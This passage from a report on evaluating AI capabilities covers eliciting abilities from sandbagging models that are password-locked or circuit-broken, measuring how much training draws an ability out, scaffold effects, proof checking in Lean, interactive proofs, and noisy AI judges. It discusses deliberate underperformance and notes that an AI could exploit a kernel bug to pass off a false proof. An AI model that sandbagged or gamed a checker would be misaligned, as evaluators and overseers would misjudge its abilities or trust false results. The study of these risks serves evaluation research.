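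This is the problem of rare successes from the previous section. A model that solves 1% of problems produces about six correct solutions per round to learn from. If it solves 1 in 100,000, it has a 73% chance of producing none in all 50 rounds.

### Newer methods and tougher locks

Evaluators can also change a model's internal activity while it runs, which researchers call steering. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a steering method on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the method worked as well as fine-tuning. On locked models from an earlier benchmark, it recovered 99% of the hidden ability in one Mistral model and 94% in another, but only 44% in Google's Gemma-2-9B.

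*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) shows how much the best elicitation method depends on the lock. It compares methods on four locked Mistral models. Two had ordinary password locks, and the other two had been "circuit-broken", which means trained in a way that disrupts the model's internal processing on the locked task. "Base" models have had only the first, long stage of training, while "instruct" models have also learned to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy after elicitation.

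| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
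| Adjusting attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

The paper's own method adjusts attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words. Its score was always close to the best in the table, and it was the highest on both instruct models, though by less than a point on the password-locked one.

The first model scored 28% after full fine-tuning and 58% with five examples in the prompt, so an evaluator who relied on fine-tuning would have underestimated it. Fine-tuning worked well on the third model, where an evaluator using only the five examples would have missed more than half of the ability. Over five trials on the first model, fine-tuning results varied by about 17 points either way.

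These results are much less favourable to fine-tuning than those of Greenblatt and colleagues, so evaluators should try several methods and keep the best. They should also retest that method on new tasks, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be inflated by chance.

### Are artificial locks too easy?

The main objection to these experiments is that an ability hidden by an artificial lock may be easier to elicit than one a model fails to show naturally. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, while other models might fail to show an ability for more complicated reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to elicit than it would normally be. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password locks may also be easier to overcome than deliberate underperformance that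 arises from a model's own goals.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if a locked model is trivial to open, opening it shows only that the lock was weak. Suppose, for illustration, that methods that work on natural gaps open an easy lock 99% of the time, and those that don't still open it 90% of the time. Opening the lock then gives only 0.14 bits of evidence that a method works on natural gaps, while failing to open it gives 3.3 bits of evidence that it doesn't. Easy locks are therefore useful for ruling out bad methods but not for confirming good ones.

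One reply is to make the locks harder to open. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a tiny model, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. When they built the lock in from the start of training instead of adding it afterwards, opening it took two to four times as many examples, but still only a small number.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls for locks that hold against the elicitation methods being tested, and for a way to show that the locked ability is still there. Otherwise, a method may fail because the locking process destroyed the ability, which would not be a flaw in the method.

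Harder locks make a success more informative, but they are still artificial. Another reply is to study abilities that nobody hid.

### How little training is enough

Language models often do much better at a task after fine-tuning, even when nobody has deliberately locked the ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues asked how small a change to a model could produce this improvement. They trained only a randomly chosen set of parameters and compared the result with full fine-tuning, which they used as the upper limit.

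Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny share of a model with billions. The share recovered followed an S-shaped curve as more parameters were trained, across several model families and kinds of task.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers that control small changes throughout a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. With 120 trained numbers, it reached 95%.

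Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, about as much as 26 characters of text. That is too little to hold a course in school maths, so nearly everything the model needed must already have been in its other parameters.

Mathematical ability may account for less of this gain than it seems. Morris and colleagues also list a score of 88% for the same untrained model from another group's tests, so part of the rise from 76% may have come from learning how to present an answer. They also note that the original training of Qwen models may have included similar problems, so some of what the 13 numbers brought out could be memory.

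### Eliciting or teaching

These experiments rest on the idea that a model needs little new information to use an ability it already has, and much more to acquire one it lacks. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) defined a measure of this information in bits.

Before the model trains on each example, we record how surprising the correct answer was to it. If the model gave the answer a probability of p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits, so it is 1 bit at 50% and 2 bits at 25%. After training, we measure the average surprise L on new questions. The excess description length is

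(s₁ − L) + (s₂ − L) + … + (sₙ − L)

Here s₁ is the surprise at the first example, s₂ at the second, and so on. The sum estimates how much the model learned from the examples that also helps it answer new questions. If the training answers are random, the sum is about zero, because learning them doesn't help with new questions.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a surprise of 2 bits, and both end up giving the right answer a probability of 90%, a surprise of 0.15 bits. The first model's surprise is 2, 1 and 0.5 bits on the first three training examples and 0.15 from then on. Its excess over that final level totals 1.85 + 0.85 + 0.35, or about 3 bits. The second model improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its excess averages 0.925 bits and totals 925. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably had the ability already, while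 the second probably had to learn it.

A few bits can be enough because an example may only need to show the model which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all fair replies. One example shows the model which kind of reply to give, and the model doesn't have to learn any arithmetic from it.

When training draws out an existing ability, each extra example adds less to the total than the one before. When training teaches a new ability, each extra example can at first add more than the one before, because the model has to see many parts of the task before it can combine them.

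*Bits That Count* tested the idea on several families of models, with tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In some cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked much of a model's best performance.

### Where the line blurs

A model can have part of an ability. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model multiplication beforehand reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100. The task then looked like one that needed only elicitation. Most real abilities probably have parts that a model has mastered to different degrees, so any cut-off between "present" and "absent" is partly a matter of choice.

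Answer format also affects measured improvement. A model that must learn to write "The answer is 12" rather than "12" improves quickly at first for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

The amount of training needed also depends on which parameters are trained. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, used reinforcement learning on a Qwen base model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training 10,000 randomly chosen parameters raised its score on the GSM8K maths benchmark from 9.5% to 9.8%, while training 10,000 chosen by a quick calculation raised it to 64%. An evaluator who trained only the random parameters might have concluded that the model couldn't do the maths.

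When models were trained on worked examples instead of with reinforcement learning, the choice of which parameters to train usually made little difference. Sehanobish and Lovering explain that worked examples move the parameters in much the same direction at every step, while the signal from reinforcement learning is so noisy that most of its updates cancel out.

A small number of examples can also make training look less extensive than it was. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reproduced the maths accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning using 100 problems and changing less than 0.5% of the parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter model, even 0.3% is 21 million parameters. The training also used the reinforcement-learning model's probabilities for each possible next word, which carry far more information than 100 correct answers.

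According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 examples of written-out reasoning brought out substantial reasoning ability in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. The smaller models may have lacked the ability or been unable to imitate those particular examples.

If a little training produces a large improvement, the ability was very probably there already, at least in part. Failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because another method might succeed. For someone assessing a dangerous ability, how easily it can be unlocked may matter more than whether it counts as already present. An ability that anyone can unlock with one example and a few dollars of computing is a risk either way.

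### Better elicitation or a better model

Evaluators of ordinary models want to know how many points a model's score could gain from better elicitation. In an early comparison, METR (2024) tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. The original version, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, solved about 5%. The June 2023 release solved 30% with the same simple tools. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best set-up.

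METR then added better prompts and tools, and had a second model choose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to work as an agent. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the original version, so OpenAI's training probably contributed less than it seemed to.

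Newer results are mixed. METR (2026) tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds, the programs that give a model tools and pass it the results, were holding models back. It compared them with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's product gave the longer time horizon in 50.7% of resampled data sets, which is nearly a tie. With GPT-5, OpenAI's product did so in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

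In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found much larger effects on a set of questions that require web browsing and reading files. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds each. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only about 6.

The 28-point difference excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool, which may account for part of the difference. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, although most people would turn it on for hard questions.

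Among the three Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. Starace also cites earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

The effects of elicitation range from nothing to almost 30 points, so evaluators can't correct a score by adding a fixed amount. They have to try several set-ups on the model and tasks in question.

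### Which models academic papers test

Many published tests of AI use an old model and little elicitation. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing.

For the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, about a third more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

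The size of the gap is less certain than it appears, because only 18% of the papers with full text available gave the date of their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for most of the others. Among 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.5 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful to use recent models, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between the two figures.

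This gap comes from the choice of model, and poor elicitation adds to it. Only 21% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small losses could compound. If nine separate choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the model version, each preserve 90% of what a system can do, only 39% is left. They acknowledge that real losses interact, so this figure is not an estimate.

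About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the study used a small, cheap model without reasoning or web access. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model. They propose a 13-item checklist of details to report, which would at least let other researchers find out.

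## Mathematical proofs: a weak checker and a strong prover

In mathematics, as in chess, a simple program can grade work that hardly anyone could produce. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

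Dent (2026) noted in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

In one 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing slice of that region (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

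The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code.

### Certificates

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by writing out

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Cole reportedly needed three years of Sundays to find the two factors, but anyone can check the multiplication in a few minutes. The factors are a certificate, meaning output that shows an answer is right and takes less work to check than to find. The checker doesn't need to trust Cole or know how he found them.

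A counterexample can also be a certificate. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That one number disproves the claim that the formula always gives primes. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results.

Most theorems need a proof instead, and an ordinary written proof is a poor certificate. It leaves out steps that the reader is expected to fill in, so only an expert can check it, and experts miss errors. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally check every result they rely on.

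### How Lean checks a proof

Every step in a Lean proof must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or theorems that Lean has already checked. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. It would have rejected a proof containing October's sign error at the step where the error occurred.

The kernel doesn't look for proofs or judge whether an approach is promising, so it needs none of the prover's ability. It can also be fast. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of Lean's newer kernels checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

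Very large proofs take more work to check. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked the mathematician who writes the Xena blog to look at it. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician recalls running out of memory and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs, and a capable AI system might find one and use it to pass off a false proof. Lean's developers reported on kernel bugs twice in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with several programs. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of these under close human supervision, along with a proof that the mathematics it accepts is free of contradictions if the set theory used in the proof is also free of them. As de Moura points out, the proof rules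 out programming mistakes in that kernel but not in the software that runs it. The developers therefore made a second version in another programming language, because that version is unlikely to share the same faults.

### What a person still has to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

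People would notice a mistake that made the statement false, because nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no value of n would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

How hard a formal statement is to check depends on how many definitions it uses. The zeta result takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so an expert can read all of it. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

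The company Axiom used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked these definitions, and considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list, making the statement false and impossible to prove.

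The Lean code may also prove less than the paper does. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, though Xena's author had no reason to expect problems.

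### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

A certificate is a single message that the checker reads. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, the checker can also ask the prover random questions.

Suppose a colour-blind evaluator holds two balls that look identical to them, and an AI system with a camera reports that one is red and the other green. The evaluator hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the system whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the system can always answer correctly. If the balls are identical, it can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time.

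An interactive proof needs two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the checker, either always or with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the checker with more than a small probability, however capable it is.

In the example, one round has a soundness error of 1/2. After k independent rounds the error is 2^−k, because the prover has to guess right every time. Each correct answer provides one bit of evidence that the balls differ. Twenty correct answers reduce the chance of being fooled to less than one in a million, though the evaluator still can't see any difference.

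Shieber borrowed this idea for his argument about the Turing test, but his argument needed questions drawn at random from all possible conversations, while the evaluator with the balls needs only a fair coin. The error bound also holds when the prover is far more capable than the checker. This is rarely true of human grading, because a clever wrong answer could persuade the grader.

### Freivalds' check

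Checking a large calculation is a more practical example. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check the answer.

Suppose a system reports that A × B = C, where A, B and C are n × n matrices. The checker picks a random column r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. Each of the three multiplications (B by r, A by Br, and C by r) takes only n² steps. If C is right, A(Br) and Cr are always equal.

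Here is an example, with semicolons between the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4]

B = [2 0; 1 5]

C = [4 10; 10 21]

The last entry of C should be 20. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | Yes |

The check finds the error half the time, and it does at least this well for any wrong answer of any size. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has an entry d that isn't zero. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the entry that multiplies d from 0 to 1 changes one of the numbers in Dr by d, so that number can't be zero in both cases. At least half of all choices of r therefore reveal the error, and after k rounds the chance of missing it is at most 2^−k.

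Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' check take at most 60 million and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error.

Checking a few entries of C directly would be far less likely to catch an error. If one entry in a million is wrong, each randomly chosen entry has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing it. Freivalds' check combines all the entries, so a single mistake has a good chance of affecting the result.

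The system must not have access to r before it gives its answer, just as students must not see exam questions in advance. A system given r = (1, 0) beforehand could put anything in the second column of C and still pass.

### How far a weak checker can reach

Some answers have no known short certificate. If a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, a map coloured that way proves it. Nobody knows a short certificate that works for every map that can't be coloured this way. A prover can still convince a checker by answering questions.

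The main technique, called the sum-check protocol, turns a claim like this into one about an enormous sum. To count a map's valid colourings, for example, the prover and checker write a formula g that equals 1 for a valid colouring and 0 for any other. The colouring is encoded as n variables, each 0 or 1, so the sum has 2^n terms. The checker never adds them up:

1. The prover states the total, K. It also sends a polynomial s(x), which gives the sum over all the other variables when the first variable has the value x.
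2. The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = K, then picks a random number r₁ from a large range and asks the prover to justify the value of s(r₁). This is a claim about a sum with one fewer variable.
3. They repeat this until every variable has a random value. The checker then calculates g at those values and compares it with the prover's last answer.

If K is wrong, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round to pass the check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a random r₁ will almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim to prove. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10^30 terms. If the polynomials have degree 3 and the random numbers come from a range of about 2^61, the chance that a false total passes every round is below 1 in 10^15.

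In 1990, Adi Shamir built on this technique to prove that two classes of yes-or-no problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems for which an interactive proof can convince a fast checker. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Fast" and "reasonable" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) One such problem is determining which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, although a complete winning strategy might be far too long to write down.

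In principle, a modest computer can therefore check answers to problems it could never solve. But the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing time, and a real AI system might find the right answer yet be unable to respond to the checker's questions. The problem also needs an exact mathematical definition. The theorem later helped inspire proposals for AI models to debate each other in front of a weaker judge.

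### One proof compared with a success rate

A checked proof that solves a problem open for decades is unusually strong evidence of what the system that found it can do. The system can't have memorised a solution that nobody had published, and a correct 199-page proof is too long to produce by luck.

Suppose a system that can solve a problem succeeds half the time, and a system that can't solve it gets a bad proof past the checker one time in a million. One accepted proof then provides about 19 bits of evidence that the system can solve the problem. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the formal statement is much easier than the real problem, the evidence falls to about 9 bits, however reliable the kernel is. Reading the statement carefully can restore most of the lost evidence.

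Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's earlier mathematical results as "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. OpenAI's October results provide the same kind of proof for many more problems. They don't show how often the model would solve the same problem if it tried again. The zeta result also did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

The success rate depends more on what counts as success than on sampling error. The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. If the problems were a random sample, the Wilson interval would run from 8.4% to 10.2%. But Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts only 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which gives a rate of about 5.9%.

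The choice of problems also affects the success rate. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026), one AI agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences (8.9%). Lean checked the proofs in both cases. The Wilson intervals don't overlap, so neither rate would have predicted the other well. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%.

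A success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results with Lean proofs, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. The ten proofs could have come from 20 attempts or 2,000.

After the October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that "we know nothing about the failure rate". The figure of 4,000 problems does give an overall rate, but using it to predict success on other problems would require knowing how OpenAI chose the 4,000. A list of open problems also gets harder as people and AI systems solve the easier ones, so the same model would probably have a lower success rate on the 3,600 or so that remain.

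Those remaining problems don't show the model's limit either. The model might solve some of them with more than a few hours of computing, and others may have no proof from the usual axioms of mathematics.

### Where checking is no longer cheap

Even in mathematics, many answers are hard to check. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems from leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. The company first said six of the solutions were probably right, then reduced this to five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

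First Proof uses a fixed list of problems, so a success rate can be calculated. But with five solved out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%. A larger set would narrow the interval, but experts would need much more time to check the proofs. If the proofs were written in Lean, its kernel would do most of the checking, and the experts would mainly have to compare the formal statements with the original problems.

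Lean also can't show whether a theorem is important. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort its open problems by significance. Marcus adds that it is unclear from OpenAI's results how well the system would work outside mathematics, and suggests that the system may depend on having answers that a program can verify. A company that wants to know whether a model can plan a research project has no program like Lean's kernel to check the plan.

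## Research proposals graded by weaker judges

Evaluators have to ask people or other AI models whether a research plan is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers' verdicts on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, while other researchers agreed with those verdicts an estimated 77% of the time.

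Evaluators may soon need verdicts like these on work by systems that understand research better than the judges do. How much evaluators can learn from the verdicts depends on how often the judges are wrong and whether they make the same mistakes.

### Turning opinions into a benchmark

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and AISI had written for a fellowship programme. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have prompted these proposals, and added some questions of their own. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the results:

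1. Four researchers scored the three proposals for a question from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were.
2. They split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues selected pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

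Before discussion, researchers who judged the same proposals agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not raise this figure. Among strongly confident verdicts, however, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, and it was higher still when the scores were far apart.

Recordings of the discussions help explain why agreement was so low. In 17% of disagreements someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can fix problems like these. But 23% of disagreements came from expecting different results, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

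The 77% measures agreement, not accuracy. Suppose each pair has a right answer and every researcher independently finds it with probability h. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

h² + (1 − h)² = 0.77

This gives an h of about 87%, so a perfect judge would score only about 87% on TASTE, and a model that scores 60% would be right about 64% of the time. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) notes growing evidence that apparent plateaus in benchmark scores can come from judges' errors rather than limits on what models can do.

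There may also be no right answer. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models can anticipate which ideas a research community will pursue. It doesn't treat a match as a sign of quality, since an idea that nobody pursued may still have been valuable. But experts who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the models' unmatched proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers, so different preferences probably don't explain the whole gap between models and people.

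### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and the other 18 scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on other benchmarks. The Wilson interval for Fable 5's score runs from about 50% to 69%, but it should be wider because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals.

Even the top score of 60% could be luck. If 19 models guessed independently, the luckiest would score about 60% on average and the unluckiest about 40%. The actual scores ran from 41% to 60%.

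Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version in which it scored one proposal at a time. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That leaves about 4 right out of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, well below chance.

Baig and colleagues trace this to a bias. The models gave a lot of weight to how well a proposal answered its question, even though both they and the researchers had instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

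A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This criticism is fair, since the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, although they then had an hour to discuss them and the models did not.

Models have done better on other sets of proposals. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), an AI judge ranked proposals for the same research question, and its order for a pair matched people's preferences 80.5% of the time, close to the 83.1% for humans. It trailed people by more when picking the best proposal (55% against 70%) and the worst one (60% against 75%). TASTE may be harder because one strong model wrote all its proposals and several rounds of filtering removed the weaker ones.

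A larger benchmark would help settle how good the models are. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. With that many independent proposals, the margin of error would shrink from about 10 points to 3.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR also tested models' judgment in November 2026. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers didn't consider any of them useful. They might have overlooked a good design, but they create evaluations for a living, so they are unlikely to have missed many. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

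### What a noisy verdict is worth

Suppose two proposals are equally likely to be the better one, so that knowing which it is would be worth one bit. If a judge is right with probability p, whichever proposal is better, one verdict provides

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Each verdict provides 0.22 bits of information if the judge is right 77% of the time, and 0.03 bits if the judge is right 60% of the time. The weaker judge therefore has to give more than seven times as many verdicts to provide the same information, even if its mistakes are independent. A simple majority vote needs 13 independent verdicts at 60% accuracy to be right 77% of the time.

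Evaluators usually want to compare two systems rather than two proposals. Suppose a new model writes the better proposal in 70% of pairs, and we want twenty-to-one evidence that it is better than the old model rather than equal to it. Judges sometimes wrongly prefer the old model's proposal and sometimes wrongly prefer the new model's, and these errors pull the new model's share of wins towards 50%.

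| Judge's accuracy | New model's share of wins | Pairs for twenty-to-one evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 36 |
| 77% | 61% | 130 |
| 60% | 54% | 940 |

An evaluator could collect 940 verdicts from an AI judge in an afternoon, so a judge that is right 60% of the time would still be useful if its mistakes were independent.

### Mistakes that judges share

Judges that learned from similar text tend to make similar mistakes, so a panel of them provides less information than the same number of independent judges. The design effect from the first section measures this loss. If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.2, a panel of 13 provides about as much information as four independent judges, and no panel of any size provides more than five would.

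Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. When models acted as judges, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable.

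Collecting more verdicts doesn't reduce errors that all the judges share. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) describes how a medical answer can win a comparison because it is clear and confident, even though it is less accurate or less safe. Suppose the more polished proposal is the better one in 60% of pairs and every judge picks the polished one. Each judge is right 60% of the time, and so is a panel of a thousand. If a developer trains a model to write more polished proposals, the model will win more comparisons without having better ideas.

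Fable 5's verdicts on proposals for the same question are a small example. A judge that is right 23% of the time is as informative as one that is right 77% of the time, but only to someone who knows to reverse its verdicts. Baig and colleagues could see the problem because they had the researchers' answers.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

A common way to correct a biased judge is to have experts grade a small sample of the same answers. To estimate how often a new model is right, the evaluator averages the judge's scores on a very large number of answers. Experts grade n of those answers, and the evaluator adds the average of the expert's grade minus the judge's. The resulting estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes.

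The judge's grades can also reduce the number of expert grades the evaluator needs. If the evaluator weights the judge's grades optimally, the number needed is 1 − r² times what it would be without a judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no such correction can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

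The main idea of the proof is short. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the judge grades by comparing the model's answer with its own. The judge's verdict is then wrong exactly when its own answer is wrong. There are two kinds of wrong verdict:

judge's errors = right answers it rejects + wrong answers it accepts

The model's wrong answers also fall into two groups:

model's errors = wrong answers the judge rejects + wrong answers it accepts

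If the judge makes at least as many errors as the model, it must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones. A rejected answer is therefore right at least half the time, so the evaluator learns little from a rejection. The variation among rejected answers is at least as large as the variation that the verdicts explain, so r² can't exceed one half for any judge that does better than chance.

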